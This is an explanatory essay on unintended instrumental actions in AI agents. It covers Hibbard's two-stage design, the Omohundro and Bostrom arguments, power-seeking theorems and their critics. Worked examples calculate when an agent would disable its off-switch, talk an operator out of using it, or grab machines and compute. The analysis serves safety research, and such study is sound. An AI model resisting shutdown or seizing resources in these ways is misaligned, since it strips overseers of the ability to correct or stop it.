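# Unintended instrumental actions in optimising agents, and whether a model-learning stage can be kept free of them

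## Agents that choose actions and stages that only learn

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) considers an AI that values only calculating the decimals of pi. Nobody has told it to harm anyone. But more computers yield more decimals, so in many situations the AI has a reason to acquire physical resources without limit and to eliminate whatever might stop it or change its goal. People could be such a threat, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that they are certainly physical resources. The AI may cooperate for as long as cooperation yields the most decimals, but Bostrom writes that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more decimals from destroying the human species.

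In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard gave the name "unintended instrumental actions" to actions that an agent's designers did not intend and that the agent chooses because they help it score higher later. To avoid such actions, he proposed building a powerful AI in two stages, the first of which only learns a model of the world. He offered a proof that this first stage takes no unintended instrumental actions. Judging that claim requires a fairly exact account of what an agent is and how it chooses actions.

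### The planning rule

Hibbard takes his framework from Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of universal AI. At each discrete time step, the agent sends an action a to its environment and receives an observation o. There are finitely many possible actions and observations. In an example from Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the action is driving down a street and the observation is a diner on the right. The history h = (a₁, o₁, ..., aₜ, oₜ) records all actions and observations so far. The notation ha means h followed by the action a, and hao means ha followed by the observation o.

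Three more ingredients complete the agent. Its environment model is a program that gives ρ(o | ha), the probability of each next observation given the history and the next action. Its utility function u assigns every history a number between 0 and 1, and this number is all that the agent has by way of preferences. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes utility count for less with each step into the future: utility n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as utility now. The planning rule then consists of three lines:

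v(h) = u(h) + γ maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

π(h) = argmaxₐ v(ha)

The first line defines the value of a history as its current utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. The second defines the value of an action as the average of v(hao) over the possible next observations o, weighted by their probability under the model. Each definition uses the other, so the calculation branches into a tree of possible futures. In the third line, the agent π takes the action with the highest value.

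Some invented numbers show how the pi example follows from this. Suppose the agent gets utility 0.1 for each step it spends computing digits on one machine, and 0.2 per step once it has two. Taking the second machine, which belongs to somebody else, takes one step, during which the agent computes no digits. Let γ be 0.9. Computing at every step on one machine is worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 and so on, or 1.0 in total. Taking the second machine first is worth 0 now and 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 afterwards, so the rule selects the theft. It selects taking the machine immediately, since computing for one step first is worth only 1.72.

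The agent's choice can change with the inputs. With γ at 0.4, the theft is worth about 0.13 and plain computing about 0.17, so the agent stays with its one machine. If γ stays at 0.9 but a failed attempt means no more digits ever, theft has the higher value only if the environment model gives it a better than five in nine chance of success. When the agent chooses theft, it does so because of the predicted consequences, since the utility function doesn't mention theft and the rule doesn't treat machines as worth having. The same calculation can favour an action that keeps the agent from being switched off.

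No real computer could run the full calculation for a sizeable environment. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, still defend studying such idealised agents. Their main example is AIXI, Hutter's model of an optimal reward-maximising agent, which they compare to a chess computer powerful enough to consider every possible combination of moves. They concede that some experts do not expect approximations of AIXI to lead to human-level AI. But they argue that a fully specified agent lets researchers prove things about a whole class of designs before anyone builds one. They cite a precedent in computer security, where Butler Lampson used theoretical models in 1973 to identify the "confinement problem".

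### Ranking actions and ranking models

The planning rule takes the environment model as given. An agent in an unfamiliar world has to learn that model, and learning is also a matter of maximising something. Hibbard treats the candidate models as computer programs. Given a record h₀ of past actions and observations, the learner picks the program q that best explains it:

λ(h₀) = argmax over q of P(h₀ | q) φ(q)

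Here P(h₀ | q) is the probability that q would have produced the recorded observations in response to the recorded actions. The other factor, φ(q), is a prior weight that favours short programs and, in the version in Hibbard's book, halves with every extra bit of length. He illustrates the first factor with a record of the observations 1, 0, 1 and a program that produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 whatever the agent does. For this program, P(h₀ | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that treats each observation as a fair coin toss fits slightly worse, at 0.125, but it would be chosen over the first if it were even one bit shorter.

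Both rules contain an argmax, and both may require an enormous search. The planning rule scores an action through v(hao), which depends on everything the model predicts will follow, whereas the score of a candidate model depends only on q and h₀. If engineers published the winning model and it set off a stock market panic, its score would not change, because the record used to score it ended before publication. The word "criterion", meaning whatever quantity a procedure maximises, therefore covers both a ranking of actions by their predicted consequences and a ranking of models by their fit to a record already made.

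The model can still represent consequences. A good model of the world will include people, plans, deception and the likely effects of publishing such a model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what agents do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. It calls a training process "consequence-invariant" if its objective and updates depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior, so that training cannot reward or penalise the finished predictor for its effects on the world.

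Calling a system a predictor does not guarantee that it only learns. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, which might do well by making the world more predictable. Similarly, suppose a traffic forecaster is scored on its accuracy over the coming year, and drivers follow its forecasts. It could gain accuracy by issuing forecasts that send everyone onto the same road, because its forecasts can affect the future observations on which it is scored. Feedback is a route by which a stage's report affects the data on which it is later scored or trained. A learner that fits last year's traffic records has no such route, at least as long as nobody uses the results to choose its next version.

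*Selection vs Control*, an essay by Abram Demski on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, draws a related distinction. In his terms, a selection process tries out candidates, scores each one and outputs a single choice, and what it tries now does not alter how good any candidate will be later. A control process gets only one path. His example is a heat-seeking missile, for which every adjustment changes what it can do next. Ranking models against a record is selection. The planning rule is harder to classify because it searches through many imagined futures to control one real one, as a chess program does. Searching hard is therefore not in itself a sign of danger, and safe designs can't be separated from unsafe ones by whether they contain a search.

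Demski also notices that the nesting can go the other way, with a control problem inside a selection process. Every evaluation takes computing time, so a clever search has to choose well what to try next, and that choice is a small control problem. A machine that has to find λ(h₀) may well face such a problem, even though the formula for λ(h₀) doesn't contain one. He offers the distinction as a rough grouping rather than a definition, and says at the end that he is still somewhat confused about it.

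### Drives, goals or actions

Hibbard's term had two older alternatives. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2007) used "drives" for tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will show unless something explicitly counteracts them. He later explained in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that these are instrumental subgoals, which he calls drives because they appear in so many different systems. Bostrom found the word short and evocative but misleading, because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might sometimes resist. He observed that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so helps most of them get what they want. He preferred to write of instrumental goals and values. His "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that some of these would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of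 situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Hibbard objects to the words "drive" and "goal" because he sees nothing in his framework for them to refer to beyond a utility function, an environment model and the actions that the planning rule selects. He does not think that a different framework would bring the goals back. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a utility function can express any set of preferences that satisfies certain basic axioms, and Hibbard concludes from this that the utility function already contains the agent's entire motivation. He warns against picturing self-protection as a separate motive that might conflict with the utility function.

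The planning rule has no part that produces a drive for self-preservation, so a designer who believes in such a drive may look for something to remove that isn't there. The designer can change the utility function, the discount factor, the model or the set of available actions. Describing the behaviour as an instrumental action instead of a drive also gives a definite test, which is whether a given action increases the agent's utility function. In Hibbard's example, a utility function that increases with human health and well-being will not motivate an instrumental action that reduces them.

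Most writers still use the older vocabulary of "goals" and "subgoals", as do the several recent definitions quoted in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is closer to Hibbard in substance. It considers an agent with a randomly generated utility function and a choice between two actions that lead to different sets of possible futures. A ranking of those sets is "weakly instrumentally convergent" if the agent is at least as likely to choose the action leading to the higher-ranked set, whatever distribution its utility function came from, and "absolutely" convergent if it does so with probability 1. The paper keeps the term convergent instrumental goal, but defines it entirely by what agents would choose.

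The scope of the thesis is also disputed. A resource's usefulness for many goals does not determine how much of it an agent will pursue, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that neither the informal nor the formal arguments show that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The thesis concerns agents in general, so this dispute matters less to the designer of a single system, who can examine what that system's criterion rewards.

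Hibbard's test is only as good as the utility function, and he cites a survey of the psychological literature by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm which concludes that people cannot accurately write down what they value. Whether an action is "unintended" also depends on the designers' intentions, which do not appear in the equations, so the planning rule picks the stolen machine the same way it picks the next digit. Hibbard judges the bad actions too numerous, complex and subtle to list and block one at a time.

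As he acknowledges, the framework assumes that the agent will go on acting, that its utility function stays constant, that it has enough computing power to finish planning within a single step, and that the environment can neither spy on it nor damage it. These assumptions are awkward when the actions in question are resisting shutdown, protecting the utility function and taking more computers. The test also requires a utility function that somebody can inspect. Bengio and colleagues worry about goal-directed behaviour that training produces without any designer having specified it. In such a system there may be no written u to check an action against, which makes it harder to avoid talking about goals.

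### The two-stage design

Hibbard's proposal addresses a circular problem: learning human values accurately requires a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already has those values. He therefore divides the work into two stages. The learning stage, which he first called π₆ and later π_model, uses the ranking of models but not the planning rule. It receives a long record of people, their surroundings and their interactions with one another, then computes the model λ(h₀) and reports it. An accurate model must cover the effects of an agent's actions, so the record must include such actions, but for safety the learning stage may not act. Surrogate agents act in its place. These are many separate AI systems, none above human level, that supply the data by talking with people. The acting stage, πₘ or π_act, then builds a utility function by questioning the simulated people in the reported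 model, and uses the planning rule to choose actions in the world.

Hibbard acknowledges that he has no proof that the acting stage avoids all unintended behaviour. His proof concerns the learning stage and relies on the record being complete before the report goes out. He remarks that this result may seem obvious. In practice, however, a physical computer has to carry out the ranking, something has to collect the record, and people will read the model and act on it. The question is therefore what must be true of the criterion, the data and the machinery for a stage that only learns to be free of unintended instrumental actions.

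## How a planning rule leads to self-protection

Hibbard keeps the planning rule out of the learning stage because of the actions the rule can select. The standard example is self-protection. Omohundro argues for it in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He predicts that unless its makers design it very carefully, the robot will resist attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He reasons that the robot can't play chess once it is off, so letting somebody turn it off has very low utility by the robot's own values.

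Omohundro's argument covers any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and whether the system consists of neural networks or theorem provers. He expects advanced systems to become like this because any other kind can lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. A theorem from economics implies that an agent is open to such losses unless it behaves as if it maximised expected utility, and an AI that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove these weaknesses before anybody exploits them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but expresses doubt about this justification.

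Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with more qualifications. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so nobody can infer a machine's goals from its intelligence. Its instrumental reasons may be easier to predict. An agent whose final goal concerns the future can often do more to achieve it if the agent still exists later, so it has a reason to survive even if it does not value survival for its own sake. Bostrom writes that such agents would care about survival "to some degree" and "under a fairly wide range of conditions".

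He doesn't regard survival as the most basic of these reasons. A program that can copy itself may lose any single copy without harm to its goal, whereas a change of goal would affect everything it did afterwards. But he allows that an agent could sometimes have reason to change its goals. For example, it might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others check that it has done so, to get better deals.

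### When disabling the switch pays

A small example shows what Bostrom's "degree" and "range of conditions" depend on. Suppose an agent receives utility 1 for each step it runs and 0 for each step it is off. After each step, an operator switches it off permanently with probability p. The agent can use one step to disable the switch, which takes effect immediately, but it receives no utility for that step. Its utility function has no term for the switch.

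If the agent leaves the switch alone, it earns 1 now and, with probability 1−p, faces the same situation one step later. The value C of carrying on therefore satisfies C = 1 + γ(1−p)C, which gives

C = 1/(1−γ(1−p))

If the agent disables the switch, it earns nothing now and 1 at every later step. That is worth γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, or

D = γ/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, carrying on is worth 5.26 and disabling the switch is worth 9, so the planning rule selects disabling. Doing one more step of ordinary work before disabling the switch is also worse than disabling it immediately, since it is worth 1 + 0.81 × 9 = 8.29.

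The agent disables the switch when D is greater than C. Multiplying both sides by the two denominators, which are positive, gives

γ(1−γ+γp) > 1−γ

Moving everything without p to the right leaves γ²p > 1 − 2γ + γ², and so

p > (1−γ)²/γ²

| Discount factor γ | Value of disabling the switch | Chance of a switch-off per step above which the agent disables it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | none |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 44% |
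| 0.8 | 4 | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.01% |

With γ at 0.5, the agent gains nothing by disabling the switch, even if it is certain to be switched off after the current step. It compares 1 now with 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which also adds up to 1. With γ below 0.5, it never disables the switch.

The probability p comes from the agent's environment model, so the agent's choice depends on how likely it thinks a switch-off is. An operator who rarely uses the switch gives the agent little reason to disable it. At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, carrying on is worth 9.17 and disabling the switch is still worth 9. But if the agent starts to behave badly and its model predicts that the operator will now use the switch more often, p can cross the threshold, so the incentive to disable the switch is strongest when the operator most needs it.

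### Shorter horizons and penalties

A designer could keep γ low to discourage this, but the effect depends on how long disabling the switch takes, because γ applies per step. Suppose an agent values utility tomorrow half as much as utility today. If disabling the switch takes a full day, the agent never does it. If it takes a tenth of a day, the discount factor per step is the tenth root of 0.5, about 0.93, and the agent disables the switch once the chance of a switch-off in each tenth of a day exceeds about 0.5%. The effect of a fixed deadline also depends on how long disabling takes. Without discounting and with p = 0.1, an agent whose task ends after five steps expects a utility of 4.10 from carrying on and 4 from disabling the switch, so it carries on. If the task lasts six steps, the figures are 4.69 and 5, so it disables the switch.

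The utility function could also penalise the act. With p = 0.1, a one-off penalty has to exceed the difference between D and C, which is 3.74 at γ = 0.9 and 89.8 at γ = 0.99. Utility in Hibbard's framework always lies between 0 and 1, so no single step can carry a penalty that large. But his utility function takes the whole history as its input, so it can assign less utility to every step after the act. For the same p, this reduction has to exceed about 42% at γ = 0.9 and 91% at γ = 0.99, and only a reduction to zero works at every discount factor.

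Even that covers only the act the designers described. Omohundro considers giving a system a kind of revulsion against changing its own code, and expects that it might build proxy agents to run the modified computations instead. Suppose the agent in the switch example could similarly talk the operator out of using the switch, which takes two steps and carries no penalty. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, this is worth 7.29 after allowing for the chance that the operator acts in between, which is still more than 5.26.

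The designers could also give the agent as much utility for being off as for running. With γ = 0.9, carrying on is then worth 10 and disabling the switch is worth 9, so the agent leaves the switch alone. But if they set the utility of being off much higher, the agent has a reason to switch itself off.

In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved a general result about this balance, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates and criticises. Thornley's agent can press a shutdown button, prevent it from being pressed, or leave it alone. The result assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by working backwards from later choices, and that it is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did about the button. Such an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what would follow with the button unpressed,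 and reliably presses it if it prefers what would follow with the button pressed. Unlike the switch example, this case has no threshold, because the agent loses nothing by interfering with the button.

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the case where someone asks the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it but drops it when told to. He argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying and resisting. This argument holds for an agent whose utility function covers the harm the operator has in mind. But an agent that values only digits of pi can believe the warning completely and still expect to produce more digits by continuing to run.

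Carissa Cullen and colleagues have tried to train agents that have no preference between histories of different lengths. In the switch example, such an agent would compare a five-step run only with other five-step runs, and within any of these, disabling the switch only loses it a step's earnings. In a small grid world where agents collect coins, an ordinary agent learns to press a button that extends the game from two steps to five, because it can then collect more. An agent with the new training chooses between the short game and the long one at random, however many coins the long game offers. Thorstad considers this a serious loss, because an agent can often do more good by working for longer.

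### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The switch example uses one utility function. Several theorems are meant to show that the same behaviour is optimal for a large class of utility functions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide a universe into regions. The agent's actions in a region can use up or produce resources, and its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy extracts resources from a region the agent doesn't care about if the agent can gain resources there without lasting cost and those resources allow a better result elsewhere than it could achieve without them. This runs counter to the argument some people had made that a powerful AI would simply ignore any such region, including the one where people live. The result also holds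 for an agent that cares about the region, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference that the region's state could make to its utility.

Their illustration is a universe made of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields a unit of energy, while flipping a bit uses a unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but gives some regions more weight than others. If a region has no weight and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all of the region's bits or all but one. If the region does have weight, the agent burns its bits or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, inhabitants with their own preferences about the bits probably wouldn't get what they want.

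Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model supports Omohundro's claim about resources better than his claim about self-protection, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on and nothing in that universe can damage it. They note that one could represent death by adding states after which the agent's actions have no effect, but they find such devices crude and somewhat ad hoc. They also assume that the agent always finds the best strategy, which they describe as more or less an assumption of omniscience.

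*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) deals with shutdown directly. The paper uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. It examines which behaviour is optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to states.

As a simple example, suppose that an agent must end up permanently in one of three states, Off, A or B, and maximises only its long-run average reward. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Off has the highest reward in two of them, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other four. If there are nine alternatives to Off instead of two, and all the rewards differ, shutdown is best in only one in ten of the possible assignments.

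Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any reward function, they consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Given any state where the agent could stay forever, at least as many of these rearrangements favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up there. Since designers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave, optimal policies tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own score.

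They also define the power that a state gives an agent. It is the average, over possible reward functions R, of the best value V\* that the agent can achieve from that state, after subtracting the reward for the state itself and rescaling:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can choose between staying where it is and moving to one other state for good, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. In this sense, an agent has more power when it has more options.

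The theorem on shutdown applies only when the agent doesn't discount the future, so it doesn't establish what a short-sighted agent would do. In the switch example, the threshold for p falls to zero as γ approaches 1, so losing one step no longer matters. The theorem also covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the analysis of power-seeking to policies that fall short of the optimum by at most a fixed amount.

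Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár went further in 2023 and considered agents that get their goals from training. In Thorstad's version, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced optimal behaviour during training. The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. For any learned reward function that makes shutdown optimal, we can create another by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state to which the agent can keep returning. The new function fits the training equally well, because the agent visited neither state in training. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, the new function makes shutdown suboptimal. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to accept shutdown.

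Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. An agent that has learned not to steal goats and garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Trained systems carry over much of what they learn to new cases, so a designer can't use the theorem to estimate how probable shutdown avoidance is. The theorem does show that a record of good behaviour would guarantee little if training left the remaining rewards undetermined.

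### Whether agents pursue what would help them

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He questions Bostrom's inference from the premise that certain things would help with many goals, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, to the conclusion that many agents will probably pursue those things, which he calls Goal Pursuit. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, his name for the claim that agents would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity, is even stronger than Goal Pursuit.

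In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes the same distinction and emphasises what an agent would have to give up. He says that being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor because they may place at least some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

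If disabling the switch has the highest value, the agent disables it. This is partly because, as Hibbard says, the utility function contains an agent's entire motivation, so the agent has no separate scruples to hold it back. But disabling the switch takes a step, and γ must be above a threshold for that step to be worthwhile. At γ = 0.5, the agent would be better off without the switch but still leaves it alone. Even when an agent does spend a step disabling a switch, this doesn't show that it would try to take over the world.

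*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also objects to counting permutations of rewards. An agent acts on the rewards it has, so it is unclear why its behaviour under shuffled rewards should matter. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If these values were swapped, he would rob her, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values, and adding blackmail and murder to his options does not make him more dangerous. Turner and colleagues concede part of this in advance, saying that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that such functions may be hard to find.

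Another of Thorstad's examples replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers would then have an easy way to make an agent harmless, or a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, and the number of states would be little help in predicting what it will do.

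This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast about actual machines. It doesn't apply to Omohundro's robot, which would stay out of Dreamland because nobody plays chess there. When a designer has specified the utility function, the calculations in the switch example don't depend on any assumption about what most utility functions favour.

### Agents with random goals

Gallow supposes, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks whether some choices are then more likely than others. For a one-off choice between any two acts, he proves that neither is more likely to be the rational one. With several acts, or a series of choices, he finds some biases. The agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its current desires in many simple cases, and to choose acts that allow it more choices later.

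In a simple game, an agent can take a prize on any of five days, and taking one ends the game. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it takes the first only one time in five, so it will probably wait. Gallow shows that this tendency to stay in the game isn't the same as self-preservation. In his example, the agent chooses between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which a surviving agent faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play.

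*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more favourable to the thesis. Once an agent no longer exists, it cannot affect how likely the various outcomes are. If it survives, it can usually change those probabilities, and under an idealising assumption it could also keep them the same as if it had died by doing nothing. If survival also requires no sacrifice, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose survival than death. It is almost certain to choose survival in the typical case, where surviving lets it shift the probabilities in every direction.

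The disagreement comes largely from what counts as an outcome. Gallow lets the outcome include the agent's choice, so an agent might prefer a history in which it didn't resist. The more favourable argument requires that a surviving agent can bring about exactly what would have happened without it. Hibbard's utility function covers whole histories, including the agent's actions, so it allows the preferences Gallow describes. The switch example didn't include such preferences, since the agent got 1 per step however it had come to be running. Goals such as winning chess games and calculating digits of pi have the same form, and for these goals survival has the value that Omohundro and Bostrom claim.

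Even the favourable argument has limits, because no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving each of the others at 1/5. An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes gets 1 from the first option and only 4/5 from the second. An agent that likes just one outcome gets 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second, so it prefers the second. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since an agent that can bring about almost any outcome has little need to choose between kinds of power.

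*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without relying on random goals. If a goal requires a machine to keep operating for some time, shutting the machine down too early necessarily sets the goal back. This is hard to deny, but it shows only that the agent loses something. In the switch example with γ = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the agent loses 0.18 from the risk of a switch-off, but disabling the switch would leave it 0.82 worse off than carrying on.

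Omohundro and Bostrom also expect agents to protect their goals, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require this. An agent that changes its goal no longer has the old one, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This argument has less force against a planning rule that compares actions before the change. If the rule can represent the change at all, it scores the change with the current utility function, so a chess robot that expects the change to stop it playing will give it a low score. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts don't provide what it needs. For an agent that follows the planning rule, promoting the goal at least has a definite meaning, which is raising expected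 discounted utility.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, concludes that people should manage instrumental goals instead of treating them as failures to eliminate. He relies on Aristotle's idea that some things are necessary only if a certain end is to come about. When people give a machine an end that takes a long time to achieve, the conditions for achieving it become necessary in this sense. Some instrumental goals may also arise by accident from training and use. The switch example supports his view for agents with long horizons. But the necessity disappears when γ is 0.5, even though the agent still earns its utility in the same way. Hibbard's learning stage is meant to remove the necessity altogether by omitting the planning rule.

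## How an agent comes to value its own computing power

The second machine in the pi example computed digits outside the agent, and the utility function counted them, so the planning rule could calculate the machine's value. But Hibbard points out that the standard framework can't express the benefit of a faster processor for running the planning rule itself, because its equations assume that the agent always completes the whole calculation, and so finds the best action, within one time step.

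The equations also leave out damage to the hardware. The switch example avoided this problem by including "off" in the model as a state with a utility of 0. This works for an agent that is either on or off, but not for one that loses half its memory and plans worse afterwards.

A real agent can only approximate the equations, so a faster processor would help it, but it can't calculate how much. Hibbard explains that it would have to use its present resources to compute what it would compute with greater ones, while the environment kept changing. A chess program that searches six moves ahead can't determine which move it would choose after searching twelve without doing the longer search.

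Hibbard also proves that an agent with adequate resources never chooses to rewrite itself if it requires a strict improvement before doing so and the environment can affect it only through its observations. Even a more accurate environment model wouldn't look like an improvement to the agent, because it would judge the new model by the predictions of its current, less accurate one. It has to learn the better model from its record of the past.

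AIXI has a related limitation. It considers only environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that this excludes environments containing another AIXI.

### What a faster computer is worth

Suppose an agent earns utility u at each step, and an upgrade would double this permanently but cost k steps without any output. Carrying on is worth u/(1−γ). Upgrading is worth 2uγᵏ/(1−γ), since the doubled output starts k steps later. The upgrade therefore pays when

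γᵏ > 1/2

With γ = 0.99, the agent will give up to 68 steps, because 0.99⁶⁸ is about 0.505 and 0.99⁶⁹ is just below 0.5. With γ = 0.9 it will give up at most 6 steps, and with γ = 0.5 it will give up none, because losing even one would leave it no better off.

If the upgrade multiplies output by g instead of 2, the condition becomes gγᵏ > 1. At γ = 0.99, a 10% improvement is worth up to 9 lost steps and a tenfold improvement is worth up to 229. Hibbard's limit on utility means that an agent already earning 0.9 per step can't earn more than 1, so it will give up at most 10 steps for any upgrade. With a deadline and no discounting, an agent with T steps left gains from doubling its output only if the upgrade takes fewer than T/2 steps.

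The factor g has to come from the agent's environment model. For the standard agent, which already plans perfectly, a faster processor has g = 1, and the agent won't give up even one step for it. But an agent can value an upgrade without being sure it will work. If its model gives the upgrade a one in ten chance of doubling output and a nine in ten chance of no effect, the average factor is 1.1, and the agent will again give up 9 steps. An agent values its own computing power as soon as its model links its hardware to its later utility.

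### Agents inside their environments

One way to make this connection is to put the agent inside the environment it models, as Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring did in two 2012 papers. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* starts with an agent whose memory the environment can alter. The agent can sometimes detect a forgery, because the record may contain an action it would never have chosen. But the environment can also cut off the last part of the record, change one observation and let the agent continue from there. The remaining actions will then all look like ones the agent would have chosen, and the environment can repeat this indefinitely.

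A reliable clock would reveal that entries were missing. Orseau and Ring argue, though without a full proof, that an environment could keep deceiving some reward-maximising agents that have such a clock once their behaviour became predictable. Hibbard considers a more hopeful case, in which an agent has a small secure memory and a larger vulnerable one. It can keep secret keys in the secure part and use them to check whether anything has altered the rest, which makes protecting the secure part an instrumental action.

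Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, let the environment run the agent's program as well as store it. Separate actions and observations disappear from the mathematics. A history is now a sequence of agent programs π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, and ρ gives the probability that the environment will produce each program after the earlier ones. The value of a history is

V(π₁...πₜ₋₁) = Σ over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁...πₜ₋₁) [γₜu(π₁...πₜ) + V(π₁...πₜ)]

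where γₜ is the weight given to step t. The only thing left to choose is the initial program, which must not exceed a certain length. Since the hardware is part of the environment, the program may be able to improve the device that runs it. Orseau and Ring note that AIXI can neither predict nor control such effects.

They illustrate the idea with a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, as in John Conway's Game of Life. Utility is 1 while a certain pattern of cells, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one that avoids them for longest. This program need not contain the utility function in any form, because whoever selected it has already done the maximising. An engineer might therefore find no goal of self-preservation in the program, even though it protected itself very well.

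The framework is hard to use because, as Orseau and Ring write, "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Hibbard objects that they give no method for computing ρ. The equation allows hardware to have a value but gives an agent no way to estimate that value.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that reason by proof about their future versions. It shows that in one logical model, naive approaches either let an agent put off an important task forever or prevent it from justifying even obviously safe changes to itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as explainable by the same rules as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail, and the paper reports both positive and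 negative results.

### Learning from past upgrades

Hibbard (2014), in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, proposes an agent that doesn't have to simulate itself or prove anything about itself. It looks back and calculates how well each of its past actions turned out. If the present step is t, the past value of the action taken at step i is

ov(i) = (Σ from j = i to t of γʲ⁻ⁱ u(hⱼ)) / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹)

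The numerator is the discounted utility the agent has received since taking the action. The denominator scales this up so that recent actions, which have a shorter record after them, can be compared with earlier ones. The agent adds these values to its history as though they were observations, then finds the program λ(h′) that best explains the enlarged history h′. It uses this program to predict the value of each possible next action and takes the one with the highest predicted value.

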